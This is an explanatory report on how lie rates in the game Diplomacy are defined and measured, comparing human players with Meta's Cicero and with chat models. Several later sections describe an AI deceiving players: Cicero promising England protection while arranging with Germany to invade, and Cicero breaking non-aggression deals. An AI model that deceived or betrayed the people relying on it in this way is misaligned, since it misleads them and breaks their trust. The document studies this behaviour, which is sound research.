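# Do AI Diplomacy players lie more than humans? How lie rates are measured and compared

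## What is being compared when people say an AI lies more or less than human Diplomacy players?

Diplomacy is a strategy board game for seven players, set in Europe just before the First World War. Each player runs one of the great powers (England, France, Germany, Italy, Austria, Russia or Turkey) and tries to take over the map. After the opening draw for countries, chance plays no part, and the outcome depends mostly on negotiation. Players make private deals with their neighbours that they can keep or break, which makes the game useful for studying lying. In 2022 a computer program first played competitively with people in the version that allows free conversation. Since then, researchers and journalists have given opposite answers about whether AI players lie more than human ones, in large part because they count different things.

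### How the game makes promises checkable

According to Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), the board has 34 provinces called supply centres, each of which sustains one army or fleet, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. Players start every turn by talking, usually in groups of two or three. They may say whatever they like, and no deal, spoken or written, is binding. Each player then secretly writes an order for each of their units, and everyone reveals their orders at the same time.

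Players mostly bargain over support. All units have the same strength, so a lone attacker cannot push out a defender. It needs a second unit, next to the target province, to give up its own move and add its strength to the attack. That second unit can belong to another player, but its support only works if it matches the order the attacking player wrote. If an army in Bohemia supports a move from Munich to Silesia, and the Munich army marches to Tyrolia instead, the Bohemian army has wasted its turn. A false statement about one move therefore does concrete harm to a player who relies on it. In one of the rulebook's worked examples, Russia falsely tells Germany that the Russian army will leave Prussia, then orders it to hold, and two German units that were counting on the space get stuck behind it.

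Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, describe the talk in Diplomacy as "cheap talk", the game theorists' term for messages that don't commit the speaker to anything. The next position on the board depends only on the players' orders, so talk matters only if it changes what somebody orders. Researchers can easily compare what players promise with what they do, because both are recorded, close together in time and in a small vocabulary of moves. If Germany writes that its fleet is going to Sweden but orders it to Denmark, a researcher can see the mismatch without having to interpret Germany's tone.

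The check applies only to what players say about their own orders for the coming turn, though. They also talk about last turn's grievances, what Turkey has been telling Italy, and how much they value the alliance. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) had annotators go through 8,878 utterances from human games, and 4,412 of them contained no intended move. Many of the others left out the unit or the place, so a reader had to work it out from the board.

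The comparison is with a player's orders, not with the results of those orders. If Germany promises to move a fleet to Sweden and orders it there, Germany has kept its word, even if a Russian fleet is ordered there too and neither moves.

### Two claims about the same program

The argument centres on Cicero, a program that Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues introduced in 2022 in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. Meta, Facebook's parent company, built it by combining a language model that writes messages with a planning module that chooses moves. Playing anonymously in 40 online league games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average.

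A later group of AI players consisted of ordinary chat models with no training for the game. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, wrote software that gives these models a text description of the board and lets them exchange messages and submit orders. According to the subtitle of Every's write-up of these contests, *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy*, the most successful models "learned to lie, deceive, and betray".

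The harshest verdict on Cicero comes from *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), which calls it "an expert liar". Members of the same group went further in an article for a general audience, The Conversation's *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans*, calling it "a master of deception". Live Science used that phrase in a 2024 headline, *'Master of deception'*, and quoted Park using it in a press statement. By contrast, Lee (2024) wrote in *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* that humans "lead the way in lying" and that Cicero is less deceptive than they are. Lee's piece summarises the study by Wongkamjan and colleagues and was published in August 2024 by the University of Southern California, where some of Wongkamjan's co-authors work.

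These claims conflict less than they seem to. Park and colleagues searched the game transcripts Meta had released for places where Cicero misled someone, and found several. They were testing Meta's description of Cicero as "largely honest and helpful", and a few clear counterexamples are strong evidence against that description. But the paper gives no lie rate for Cicero or for the people it played with. Cicero could therefore deserve the name "expert liar" on this evidence and still lie less often than the average club player.

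Lee's line makes a comparison with people, so it needs a human baseline, which the study behind it provides. But the study also uses more than one measure, and the results differ. Software that compared messages with orders found that humans broke commitments more often than Cicero did. Yet Wongkamjan and colleagues report that human players, asked to mark incoming messages they thought were lies, marked Cicero's more often than each other's. Someone who had seen only the players' marks could have written the opposite headline in good faith. Lee also quotes Jonathan May, who co-wrote the study, as saying that what Cicero writes is "not reflective of what it's actually doing". That is hard to reconcile with "less deceptive" unless deception means something narrower than saying one thing and doing another.

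### Four things one might count

A self-labelled lie is a message that its sender marked as a lie when sending it. The method comes from *It Takes Two to Lie*, a 2020 study by Peskov, Cheng and colleagues. Players chatted through a bot that passed on a message only after the sender had marked it as true or as a lie. They used a definition from older research, in which lying means saying something you know is false in order to deceive the listener. Under this definition, a player who repeats a false rumour in good faith has not lied, and neither has one who says something absurd as a joke.

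Researchers ask senders to label their own lies because only the sender knows what they knew when they wrote the message. But this requires trusting the sender, and the lies counted depend on the instructions. Peskov and colleagues asked players to mark a long message as a lie even if most of it was true, because the truth can serve as cover. Wongkamjan and colleagues also let players mark hedging about an alliance, or anything else that felt deceptive to them, and added a "neutral" option. A more basic problem for studying AI players is that Cicero marked none of its own messages, so it has no lie rate on this measure.

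A perceived lie is a message that its receiver marked as a lie, so it measures the receiver's suspicion, whatever the sender intended. Peskov and colleagues call a true message that the receiver disbelieves a "Cassandra". A truthful player with a bad reputation could collect many of these, while a skilled liar would have very few messages marked as lies.

A broken commitment is a stated move that does not appear in the speaker's final orders. Wongkamjan and colleagues write this as a function. Let *a* be an action that player *i* tells player *j* that *i* will take, and let *A*ᵢ be the set of orders that *i* finally submits. Then

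BC(*a*, *A*ᵢ) = 1 if *a* ∉ *A*ᵢ, and 0 if *a* ∈ *A*ᵢ.

The function gives 1 if the promised action is missing from the final orders and 0 if it is there. Accepting another player's proposal counts as promising it. The idea goes back to Kramár and colleagues, whose artificial agents made deals in a formal notation. Each contract lists the actions it allows, and any other action violates it, so no interpretation is needed. Human players write in English, so their messages have to be turned into moves before the formula can be applied. The 2024 study used a move parser for this, software that rewrites a sentence in a formal notation for its meaning and picks out the moves it mentions.

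The formula has no term for what the speaker knew or wanted, or for time. Read literally, it gives 1 even when a player makes a promise, reconsiders, and openly withdraws it before the deadline, although the surrounding text refers to changes of plan that the player kept quiet about.

Deception is the broadest of the four and means causing a false belief in another player. It is what most people care about, but it is also the hardest to measure, because you would have to know what England believed before and after Germany's message. Wongkamjan and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and use lies and broken commitments as stand-ins.

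Researchers also disagree about whether deception requires intent. The definition Peskov and colleagues gave their players assumes that a liar has knowledge and an aim. Park and colleagues deliberately leave both out. They define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth, which a system can do without literally having beliefs or goals. Their reason is practical, since nobody has settled whether a program believes anything, and that uncertainty doesn't help the people it misleads. They propose asking whether the system behaves in ways that we would call deceptive in a human.

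An obvious objection is that this definition leaves out intent, which separates a deceiver from someone who is merely wrong. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to paper suggesting AI systems are already skilled at deceiving*, Harin Sellahewa, a computing dean at the University of Buckingham, raised the question of whether the systems had acted "intentionally". Park and colleagues partly answer this objection. They exclude accidents by requiring a regular pattern that results from optimising for something other than accuracy. In Diplomacy, the requirement about optimisation excludes little, because every player, human or AI, is playing for supply centres. The definition therefore depends almost entirely on the word "systematic", and they do not say how often a behaviour must occur to count as systematic.

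### One promise, scored four ways

Wongkamjan and colleagues base their definitions on a single exchange. England has a fleet in Norway, and Germany has one in the Skagerrak, the sea to its south. England offers to support the German fleet into Sweden. Germany agrees, but when the players reveal their orders, it has not ordered its fleet there.

Suppose Germany meant to attack Norway all along and orders its fleet from Skagerrak to Norway. Germany knew the agreement was false while typing it and, if candid with the researchers, marks it as a lie. The promised move is missing from Germany's orders. England believed something untrue and used its fleet's turn to support a move that never came. Only the measure based on the receiver's perception is likely to miss the lie, because the better Germany deceives England, the less likely England is to suspect it.

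Suppose instead that Germany was sincere, then got worried about France and sent the fleet to Denmark without telling England. Germany had marked the message "true", which was correct at the time, but the formula still gives 1. Wongkamjan and colleagues count this as deception even though Germany may have had no deceptive intent, because the agreement shaped what England believed and perhaps what England ordered. Someone who thinks deception requires intent will disagree, at least at first. But once Germany changes its plan and notices that England is still relying on the old one, keeping quiet begins to look like a choice. Labels on messages can't record that choice, because Germany sent no message to label.

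This version matters for Cicero because Cicero recomputes its plan every time it sends or receives a message, then plays the latest plan. A promise can therefore be accurate when sent and out of date ten minutes later. Park and colleagues argue that this cannot explain at least one of their cases.

In the third version, Germany means to go to Sweden but writes "Norway" by mistake. Under the rules, a legal order stands even if the player wrote it in error. The order sheet is now identical to the one in the planned betrayal, and Germany gets the same score for a broken commitment, though it told no lie. In a footnote, Wongkamjan and colleagues allow for such honest mistakes and add that a traitor might also say "typed in their order wrong, sorry!" afterwards. If the apology is false, it is a lie in the full sense, but the formula does not apply to it because it mentions no future move.

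Slips like this are common among chat models. In tests by Duffy and colleagues, the game engine rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of the models' orders as invalid. Their software asks the model to try again and, if that fails, leaves the unit where it is. A model that made a sincere promise about Sweden and then wrote an invalid order would look, on the board, like one that deliberately broke its promise.

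Finally, suppose Germany is planning to attack Norway but promises nothing. It writes only that Sweden would be a valuable centre to own and that Russia has left it undefended, and both statements are true. England concludes that Germany will move to Sweden and orders the support. Germany never stated a move, so it has no commitment to break. Its message also isn't a lie under the definition that Peskov and colleagues gave their players, since it said nothing false, though they note that skilled liars work like this. Under the looser instructions of 2024, Germany might well mark the message as a lie. On any account that considers intent, it is plainly deception. Wongkamjan and colleagues mention top players who deceive on purpose without ever saying anything untrue, and a player like that could finish a game with no broken commitments.

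| What Germany did | Self-labelled lie | Perceived lie | Broken commitment | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed to Sweden, always meant to attack Norway | Yes, if Germany labels candidly | Only if England suspects | Yes | Yes |
| Agreed sincerely, later chose Denmark and told nobody | No | Only if England suspects | Yes | Yes for Wongkamjan and colleagues; no if intent is required |
| Agreed sincerely, wrote the wrong order | No | Only if England suspects | Yes | No if intent is required; arguably yes if the effect on England is enough |
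| Said only true things in order to mislead | Depends on the instructions | Only if England suspects | No | Yes |

Park's definition doesn't fit in the table because it describes a pattern of behaviour, while the table describes single turns. One betrayal in Sweden would not meet the definition, but a Germany that betrayed its neighbours game after game would. The Germany that keeps changing its mind might also meet it, if the changes reliably leave its allies exposed and Germany better off.

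The planned betrayal differs from the change of mind and the miswritten order in Germany's intent, meaning the orders it was planning when it sent the message. Cicero's software can log those orders. The human players in the 2024 study also entered their planned moves, but they did so before negotiations began, and so before they had promised anything. A human who planned to move to Norway, honestly agreed to move to Sweden instead, and then went back to the original plan would leave the same record as one who never intended to keep the agreement.

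### What goes into a lie rate

A lie rate is a fraction that depends on four choices: who does the labelling, what definition they use, which cases go in the numerator, and what total is the denominator.

The total that lies are divided by is the easiest of these to overlook. If a player sends 200 messages in a game, makes 20 promises about moves, and breaks 5 of them, the per-message rate is 2.5 per cent and the per-promise rate is 25 per cent. Wongkamjan and colleagues divide by messages, whereas Duffy and colleagues measure the share of promises the models broke. Comparing one kind of rate with the other could show a tenfold difference between two players who behaved identically. Small talk also lowers a player's per-message rate, even if the player keeps no more promises.

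The name given to the behaviour being counted can also mislead. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), which tests language models in simpler games than Diplomacy, reports an average "lying rate" of 56.6 per cent. This rate counts departures from a public promise, which this report calls broken commitments, and doesn't show what the model intended when it made the promise. The paper warns that a single rate combines different kinds of behaviour, and it sorts the departures by whether they benefited the model and how they affected the group.

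The phrase "master of deception" comes from a paper that gives a definition and a handful of cases its authors judged deceptive, but no total to divide those cases by. The claim that "humans lead the way in lying" comes from a study that does report rates. But Cicero marked none of its own messages as lies, so the study's only deception figures that compare what humans and Cicero did, rather than what others suspected, are the rates of broken commitments per message sent, as detected by software.

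## How often do human players say they are lying?

When human Diplomacy players label their own messages, they mark about one in twenty as a lie. The figure comes from *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), for which Peskov and colleagues ran twelve games with only human players and collected 17,289 messages. The people in the 2024 Cicero games also labelled their messages, but they were playing alongside a program.

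### Twelve games with a lie button

*Gathering Language Data Using Experts* (Peskov, 2022) describes recruiting players from Diplomacy forums, tournaments and board game clubs. Players had to know the rules but didn't have to pass a skill test, so beginners played alongside tournament veterans who had played over 100 games. The average player had played more than 50. Four out of five players were male, and players tended to rate themselves better than average at lying. The researchers invited good players back, so fewer than 84 people filled the 84 places.

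A bot on Discord, a messaging platform, collected the senders' labels, and players entered their moves on a separate website. Senders could mark a message only as true or as a lie, and recipients then marked whether they believed it. A game could last a month. Players got $10 for starting, at least $40 for finishing and a share of $24 for winning. Another $10 went to the player who told the most successful lies, meaning messages that the sender marked as lies and the recipient believed.

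### The counts

To train software to detect lies, Peskov and colleagues split their games into nine for training, one for tuning and two for testing. Their summary counts cover the nine training games, but readers can work out counts for the two test games from the results.

| Games | Messages | Self-labelled lies | Perceived lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine training games | 13,132 | 591 (4.5%) | 566 (4.3%) |
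| Two test games | 2,475 | 207 (8.4%) | about 166 (6.7%) |

The self-labelled lie rate across these eleven games is 5.1 per cent. The rate in the test games is nearly double the rate in the training games, so a couple of unusual games can change the average a good deal. A different set of games would probably give a different human rate to compare with an AI player's. Meta also removed 5 per cent of turns from Cicero's training data, but Meta chose that cut-off, so it doesn't corroborate the human figure.

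The perceived rate is slightly too low because recipients didn't label every message. Under 10 per cent of the labels are missing, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for HateOffensive*, which describes this dataset despite its title.

In the nine training games, senders and recipients marked almost the same number of lies, but they mostly marked different messages. In the test games, recipients caught 42 of the 207 lies, so their recall (the share of lies caught) was 20 per cent.

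The paper also contains the sentence "Humans spot 88.3% of lies", which can't be right if it means the share of lies that people caught. The figure does match the share of all messages, true and false, that recipients judged correctly. The paper gives recipients an F1 score of 22.5 per cent for lies. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged messages that really were lies:

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + false alarms)

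Recipients caught 42 lies and missed 165, so an F1 of 0.225 implies about 124 false alarms. They therefore misjudged about 289 of the 2,475 messages and got 88.3 per cent right. Someone who believed every message would have scored higher, at 91.6 per cent, because so few messages were lies.

Precision was about 25 per cent, so about three out of four messages that recipients marked as lies were true according to the sender. That is still roughly three times the precision recipients would have had if they had marked the same number of messages at random.

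### Who lies, and when

Lying varied a lot between players and over time. The researchers watched the games as they ran and found that no player marked more than about 20 per cent of their messages as lies. In one game described in detail, senders marked 8 per cent of messages as lies and recipients marked 3 per cent. Italy, the most successful liar in that game, deceived Turkey with a promise of non-aggression in the opening year, 1901. In 1906 it lied to England before turning on England. Lies peaked in 1907, when Italy told each of the other surviving players that it would accept a draw, then attacked.

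The paper prints one full conversation from this game, between Italy and Germany. The two exchange about 130 messages before either marks one of their own as a lie. Later, Italy lies often. A sample from the first half of the conversation would make Italy look consistently honest.

### How far to trust the labels

These rates come from volunteers who labeled each message they sent as true or a lie, knowing that researchers were studying deception. They may have admitted to too few lies. People don't like calling their own statements lies, and Peskov and colleagues cite earlier research in which participants preferred to speak of degrees of deception. The players also had only two buttons, so they could easily have marked a doubtful message as "true".

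For example, late in the printed conversation, Germany confesses that some turns earlier it had been drawing out Italy's plans for southern France to pass them to the French player. Germany had marked all those friendly questions as true. A question can't be false, so these labels arguably fit the definition the players were given, but Germany was working against an ally who trusted it.

Players also have to label a message when they send it, before they know how the turn will end. In *Applying the Way of the Owl*, Munro (2006), a longtime organiser of Diplomacy games, describes offering two players support into the same supply centre. One of them will be let down, but either offer could turn out to be true until the deadline, and Munro wonders whether they were lies when made. A player who thinks this way can sincerely label both offers "true".

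Other features of the study push the rate up. The $10 prize went to the player with the most believed lies, so players who wanted it had a reason to label borderline messages as lies. The researchers kept the prize small for this reason. Partly true messages also counted as lies, so a page of honest planning could count as a lie because of one false sentence. However, a message containing three separate lies counted only once. The study seems more likely to undercount lies than to overcount them, because so much deception in Diplomacy involves no false statement, but nobody has measured the size of the error.

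The labelling may also have changed how people played. Having to press "lie" before sending a lie could discourage some players from lying, and having to judge every incoming message probably makes people more suspicious. All twelve games had the buttons, so there are no games without them from the same players for comparison.

The players talked about the buttons. Italy told Germany that a joke about brewing lager would get a "thumbs down", even though Italy didn't think Germany had meant to deceive. Germany marked "You are my favorite" as a lie on the grounds that Italy's favourite was clearly Austria. These jokes went into the data as perceived lies. Later, when the two were quarrelling, Italy wrote "all thumbs up from me", apparently meaning that it was still marking Germany's messages as true, but it labelled its own message a lie.

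### Why one message in twenty is a lot

Even at a rate of 5 per cent, players admit to many lies in a game because they send so many messages. In the nine training games, the average player sent about 208 messages per game and marked nine of them as lies. Seven players form 21 pairs, so each game had an average of about three admitted lies per pair, including pairs at opposite ends of the board with little to discuss.

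Many of the other messages give players little opportunity to lie about moves, since about half of the utterances annotated for Wongkamjan and colleagues contained no intended move. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) points out that deals usually benefit both sides, so players often have no reason to break them.

A few lies can do great damage even when most of a player's messages are honest. University of Maryland's *Diplomacy*, the web page for the dataset, reproduces an eleven-message conversation between Russia and Turkey. Russia opened by proposing an alliance, then agreed that both would stay out of the Black Sea. Russia marked both messages as lies, and Turkey believed them. Russia soon moved a fleet into the Black Sea, and by autumn 1905 Turkey had no supply centres left. The players labelled the other nine messages as true, including Russia's closing apology for the betrayal. Italy was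 also attacking Turkey, so the two lies were not the only cause of its defeat.

### Counting broken alliances instead

An older study, *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015), counted relationships in records of 249 online games with 145,000 messages. Nobody had labelled any lies, so the researchers worked from the players' orders. They treated two players who repeatedly supported each other's units as friends, and counted invading a friend's territory or supporting a friend's enemy as a hostile act.

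In these games, 35 per cent of friendships that had lasted two seasons ended. Each game year has two seasons, spring and fall. For pairs who had helped each other for ten seasons or more, the probability of betrayal was 23 per cent. The paper doesn't give a time window for these percentages, so they are hard to turn into a rate per game. Friends were about five times as likely to become enemies as enemies were to become friends.

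These percentages are far higher than 5 per cent, but they don't contradict it. Suppose two allies exchange 70 messages, about the average for a pair in the 2020 training games, and the only lie is one message hiding a planned attack. When the attack comes, the alliance ends in betrayal with a lie rate of 1.4 per cent. Betrayal in this sense doesn't even require a lie, since a player who says nothing and then invades an ally counts as a betrayer. Constant lying doesn't count unless the player also attacks.

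Niculae and colleagues used a stricter definition to study the language of betrayal. The two players had to support each other at least twice in a row over at least three seasons, and the friendship had to end with at least two hostile acts. The public version of their data, described in *Diplomacy Betrayal Dataset* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2016), contains 250 such betrayals and 250 similar friendships that lasted. The researchers chose equal numbers of each, so the 50% betrayal rate is not an estimate of how often people betray their allies.

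Niculae and colleagues found that future betrayers wrote more cheerfully than comparable loyal friends, and used fewer planning words such as "next" and "thereafter" than their victims did. The differences were small. A program using such cues could tell friendships that would end in betrayal from ones that would last 57 per cent of the time, against 52 per cent by chance. They say that the victims did no better than chance, but this follows from how the study selected its cases. A player who saw the attack coming would have stopped helping the attacker, and the friendship would have looked different in the records.

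### Do strong players lie less?

Some leading players think lying is usually bad strategy. Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy champion, said in an interview that it tends to be counterproductive, especially for short-term gains, because a player exposed as a traitor struggles to find useful allies afterwards. Siobhan Nolen, president of the North American Diplomacy Federation, has said that most elite players avoid lying and that reputations follow people from one tournament to the next. Meta similarly writes on its web page about Cicero that building trust and cooperating are the only way to win, though it had an interest in making this claim because it was promoting a program it described as honest.

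Munro, also an experienced player, agrees that trust matters for most of the game but calls the well-timed lie "a vital tool" for anyone who wants to win alone. Munro thinks players who claim never to lie are either fibbing or not playing the game to its full potential. Paul Windsor, a player who once worked as a federal investigator, thinks most Diplomacy players lack confidence in their lying, and that the first thing a player says is rarely a lie. Russia's opening message to Turkey was an exception.

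These are opinions, and experts have good reason to present themselves as honest. The player who deceived everyone about the draw as Italy was an expert. When Germany accused that player of lying, the player replied that they had a reputation in the hobby for being sincere, and marked that message as a lie. Despite their apparent disagreement, Goff and Munro both think a player should lie rarely and choose the moment carefully, which would produce a low rate of lies per message even among ruthless players.

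If strong players do lie less, the choice of human baseline matters, because Cicero was much stronger than the average player in its league. It could look honest compared with an average player but not with a strong one. Players in Cicero's anonymous league also had less reason to protect their reputations than the 2020 players, who came from a community in which many could expect to meet again. In the game with the lying Italy, somebody leaked who Italy was. Peskov and colleagues recorded their players' experience but published no lie rates by experience or skill, so their 5 per cent covers beginners and experts together.

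## Was Cicero built to be honest, and did it deceive anyway?

Meta designed Cicero so that its messages about its own moves would match the orders it was planning at that moment. But the design didn't make Cicero stick to a plan, announce a change of plan or mention an attack, and its games contain exchanges that most people would call deceptive. Bakhtin and colleagues outline the design in their 2022 paper, and most of the working detail is in the supplement, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022).

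### From a plan to a message

Cicero chooses its moves before it writes its messages. Its planning module uses the board and the conversations so far to estimate what each of the other six players will probably order, then picks one set of orders for Cicero. Brown and colleagues limited it to a single set "to avoid inconsistency between dialogue and behavior". The planner also picks orders to suggest to the player Cicero is about to message. It chooses the ones that are best for Cicero among those the recipient might plausibly follow and a human might plausibly propose. Meta calls the two sets of orders together the message's intent. Cicero's planned orders for itself are the part that matters for honesty.

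A language model then writes a message based on the intent, the board and the conversations. For example, if Cicero plans to enter Bulgaria with the recipient's help, the model might write a request for support into Bulgaria. Several filters check the draft before Cicero sends it.

Cicero replans after every message and plays its latest plan, so the orders behind an early message can be quite different from the ones it finally gives. It sent and received an average of 292 messages per game, or about 18 per turn over the 16 negotiating turns of a full-length league game. Almost any of those messages could change the plan.

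### What Meta used its lie detector for

To learn how players put plans into words, the language model needed examples of messages paired with the plans behind them. Meta had 12.9 million messages from webDiplomacy, but no record of what the players were planning when they wrote them. The obvious substitute was the orders each player finally gave, but if a player wrote "I won't attack Belgium" and then attacked Belgium, that pairing would teach the model to write "I won't attack Belgium" when it planned to attack Belgium.

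Meta instead trained a second model to label each message with the moves it seemed to announce. This labelling model learned by predicting players' orders from their conversations, and the team tried to keep liars out of its training data. Nobody had marked the lies, so the team looked for turns that were likely to provoke a complaint. They gave each turn a "lie score":

*L*(*s*ₜ, *D*ₜ) = maxᵢ,ⱼ Σₘ *P*ᵢ→ⱼ(*m* | *s*ₜ₊₁, *D*ₜ)

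Here *s*ₜ is the state of the game in turn *t*, *D*ₜ is the dialogue in that turn, and *s*ₜ₊₁ is the state at the start of the next turn, when everyone has seen the orders. *P* is the probability, estimated by an earlier dialogue model, that player *i* would send player *j* a message *m*, such as "you lied to me last turn". For each pair of players, the formula adds up these probabilities over a set of such messages. The turn's score is the highest total for any pair, so one likely accusation is enough to make it high. The team removed the 5 per cent of turns with the highest scores.

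The score predicts accusations, so it is closer to a measure of perceived lies than of self-labelled ones. A lie that the victim would never notice gets a low score, and an honest player who miswrites an order could get a high one. Removing the suspicious turns still improved labelling, raising the share of correct predictions from 93 to 97 per cent in a test on 194 messages that the researchers had labelled by hand.

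Brown and colleagues trained the model that writes Cicero's messages on all 12,901,662 messages except 20,563 that they set aside for validation, so some online explanations are wrong to claim that it imitated only truthful players. In the paper's diagram of the training process, the "truthful" restriction appears only at the labelling model. Park and colleagues blur the distinction between the two models when they write that Meta trained Cicero on a truthful subset of the data. Andrew Goff, the Diplomacy champion who worked on Cicero with Meta, said in comments for Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* that the language model had to overcome "the density of human lying in the training data".

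Meta could keep the lying messages in the training data because of how it labelled them. The labelling model should give the false message about Belgium the plan "stay out of Belgium", because that is the plan the message states. The language model then learns to write such a message only when the plan really is to stay out. During a game, Cicero's honesty about the current turn depends on the planner supplying its real plan and the language model following it.

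### How often messages contradicted the plan

The language model mostly followed the plan. Two expert players who co-wrote the paper judged messages that it generated for 126 game situations. They rated 92.86 per cent as consistent with the plan, which leaves nine that were not. A version without intents produced 21 inconsistent messages, and a version that saw neither the intents nor the board produced 30. The experts knew that software had written all the messages, but not which version had written each one.

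That test doesn't show how often Cicero contradicted its plans in real games. The experts had chosen the situations because they were interesting, and the messages had not yet gone through the filters.

The filter Meta built to catch such contradictions provides a better guide. It uses a model that predicts a player's orders from the conversation, and compares the probability of Cicero's planned orders with and without the draft message. If the message lowers that probability by more than 0.005, Cicero discards it. To set this threshold, the team used 1,013 messages from five games that an early version of Cicero had played against people. In 20 of them, about 2 per cent, the content didn't match the plan. The filter caught 13 of these 20 (65 per cent), but also discarded 24 per cent of the messages that did match. With only 20 cases, the true share of mismatches it catches could be anywhere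 from about 40 to 85 per cent.

If these figures held in the league games, just under 1 per cent of Cicero's messages, or around 50 of the 5,277 it sent, would have contradicted its plan at the time. This is a rough estimate, because the finished program differed from the early version and had other filters that might have caught some of these messages.

Some contradictions are plainly mistakes. In a test game where Cicero played Austria, it suggested that Italy move an army to Venice, then wrote that it was "not a fan" of the move, though it had nothing to gain from contradicting itself. Italy, played by one of the researchers, objected: "You suggested I move to Venice!"

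### Where the design leaves room for deception

The planner chooses orders only for the current turn. For later moves, up to the next season's, Cicero relies on a model that predicts which moves a human would talk about at that point in the conversation. This model learned from the labels on human messages, so it learned what players claimed they would do, including their false claims. When Cicero offers help next season, the planner hasn't chosen orders to provide it, and the contradiction filter can't catch this because it checks only the current turn's orders. Intents extend no further than next season, so they can't cover all of a non-aggression pact with no end date.

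Cicero's own promises also have little influence on its final orders. The planner chooses the orders *a*ᵢ that maximise

*u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) + λ log τᵢ(*a*ᵢ)

where *u*ᵢ is the score Cicero expects, given its predictions π₋ᵢ about the other players. The term τᵢ(*a*ᵢ) is the estimated probability that a human would give those orders after the same conversations, and λ, the weight on that term, is 0.003. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the average player gets about 0.143.

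Suppose a human who had made a certain promise would be ten times as likely to keep it as to break it. Cicero then gets a bonus of 0.003 × ln 10 for keeping it, or about 0.007, which is about a twentieth of an average player's score. If breaking the promise would raise its expected score by more than that, Cicero breaks it. The exact threshold would vary because the planner adjusted some of its weights to the position.

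According to Brown and colleagues, even this small weight made Cicero prefer orders that fit the dialogue when several options were about equally good. But the term rewards doing what people usually do after a similar conversation, and people sometimes break their word. For the other players, Cicero used weights ranging from 0.001 to 0.3, so it mostly predicted that they would stay closer to normal human behaviour than it did.

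Meta also didn't want Cicero to reveal its plans to the players it was about to attack. Brown and colleagues compare doing so to announcing in rock-paper-scissors that you are going to play rock. They added a filter that estimates the value of each message. Cicero drafts eight messages and predicts how the recipient would respond to each and how well Cicero's planned orders would then do. If the best and worst drafts differ by at least 0.007 in expected score, or by a factor of 1.1, Cicero discards the bottom three and picks one of the other five at random. The team set these thresholds so that the filter would apply about 15 per cent of the time.

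A draft that warned France about an attack on Belgium would probably score poorly in this comparison, because France would defend Belgium. When Cicero is planning an attack, the filter favours messages that leave the victim unprepared, though it never writes a lie itself and can just as easily favour a true and helpful suggestion. By Park and colleagues' definition of deception, which doesn't require intent, this filter is the closest thing in Cicero to deception by design.

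Cicero can also mislead by choosing what to mention. An illustration in the paper shows sample messages for a plan in which England lands an army in Norway and moves aggressively against Russia in the Barents Sea. England tells Germany about both moves but asks Russia only whether it would mind an army in Norway. Nothing England tells Russia about its plans is false, but a Russian player who relied on the message could be badly surprised.

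Cicero could also mislead a player by staying silent. A separate model, trained on when humans send messages, decides whether Cicero should write to a player. It takes the board and the conversation as input but not Cicero's plan, so it can't choose silence to hide a particular attack. It could still copy humans who tend to go quiet in positions where they are about to attack.

The same limitation means that when Cicero drops a promise, nothing prompts it to tell the other player. Meta added a rule that made Cicero try to contact players it planned to cooperate with, but there was no equivalent rule for when it abandoned such a plan.

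Cicero could also give two players incompatible accounts without any part of the software having selected that as a strategy. To reply quickly enough in the league's five-minute turns, Meta ran the conversation with each opponent on a separate machine, while another machine kept Cicero's orders up to date. The machine writing to England would restart its message if England wrote, but not if Germany did, so the message could rest on a slightly outdated plan.

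### The cases Park and colleagues found

Park and colleagues released their findings as a preprint in 2023 and published them in the journal *Patterns* in May 2024. They argue that a commitment is honest only if the player means it when making it and then keeps it. They give examples of Cicero violating both conditions.

Park and colleagues' main example comes from game 438141, in which Cicero played France. Cicero and Germany discussed which of them should move into the North Sea and settled on an invasion. Cicero then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. After that, it told Germany to go ahead, adding "England thinks I'm supporting him". Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception and argue that a change of mind can't explain it, because Cicero had already planned with Germany to betray England when it made its agreement with England.

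If a human had sent those messages in that order, we would have little doubt that they planned the deception. The evidence is weaker for Cicero, because its intents are lists of orders and can't include a goal like "make England feel safe". The planner could have chosen to attack England after Cicero talked to Germany, switched to supporting England after Cicero talked to England, and switched back when Germany replied. Alternatively, the promise to England may have contradicted the plan and passed the filter by mistake, or come from a machine using an old plan.

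Another possibility is closer to what Park and colleagues have in mind. The language model had access to Cicero's conversations with all six other players, and it was trained on human games in which double-crosses were common. It may have continued a double-cross the way human players usually do, even though the planner had produced no such scheme.

We can't tell from the messages alone which of these happened. Park and colleagues describe them as selected messages, and an omitted message could have changed Cicero's plan. The intent behind the promise to England would be much better evidence. If that intent was to support England, the promise was sincere in Meta's sense, and if it was to help Germany, the promise was false when Cicero sent it.

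*We need to talk about Cicero*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes through the same messages and accepts that Cicero could technically have changed its plan after each one. The essay argues that this is no defence, because what matters is whether Cicero's words and actions misled England and left it worse off. That seems right for at least the last message, when Cicero was describing England's mistaken belief to the player who was about to exploit it. This is deception on any definition that doesn't require intent, but it doesn't prove that Cicero planned it from the start.

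In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to set up a demilitarised zone, an area that both promise to keep their units out of. It soon proposed to Germany that they attack England instead. Park and colleagues class this as a betrayal, but a change of plan easily explains it. Players usually want a demilitarised zone to last for several turns, and Cicero's planner considered only one. Park and colleagues describe the proposal to Germany but not Cicero's final orders, which would determine whether this counts as a broken commitment.

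In another case, Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia after the two had agreed not to attack each other. Again, the agreement covered future turns that the planner had never considered. When the human playing Russia asked why, Cicero replied, "To be honest, I thought you would take the guaranteed gains in Turkey," and said it had expected Russia to betray Austria after that.

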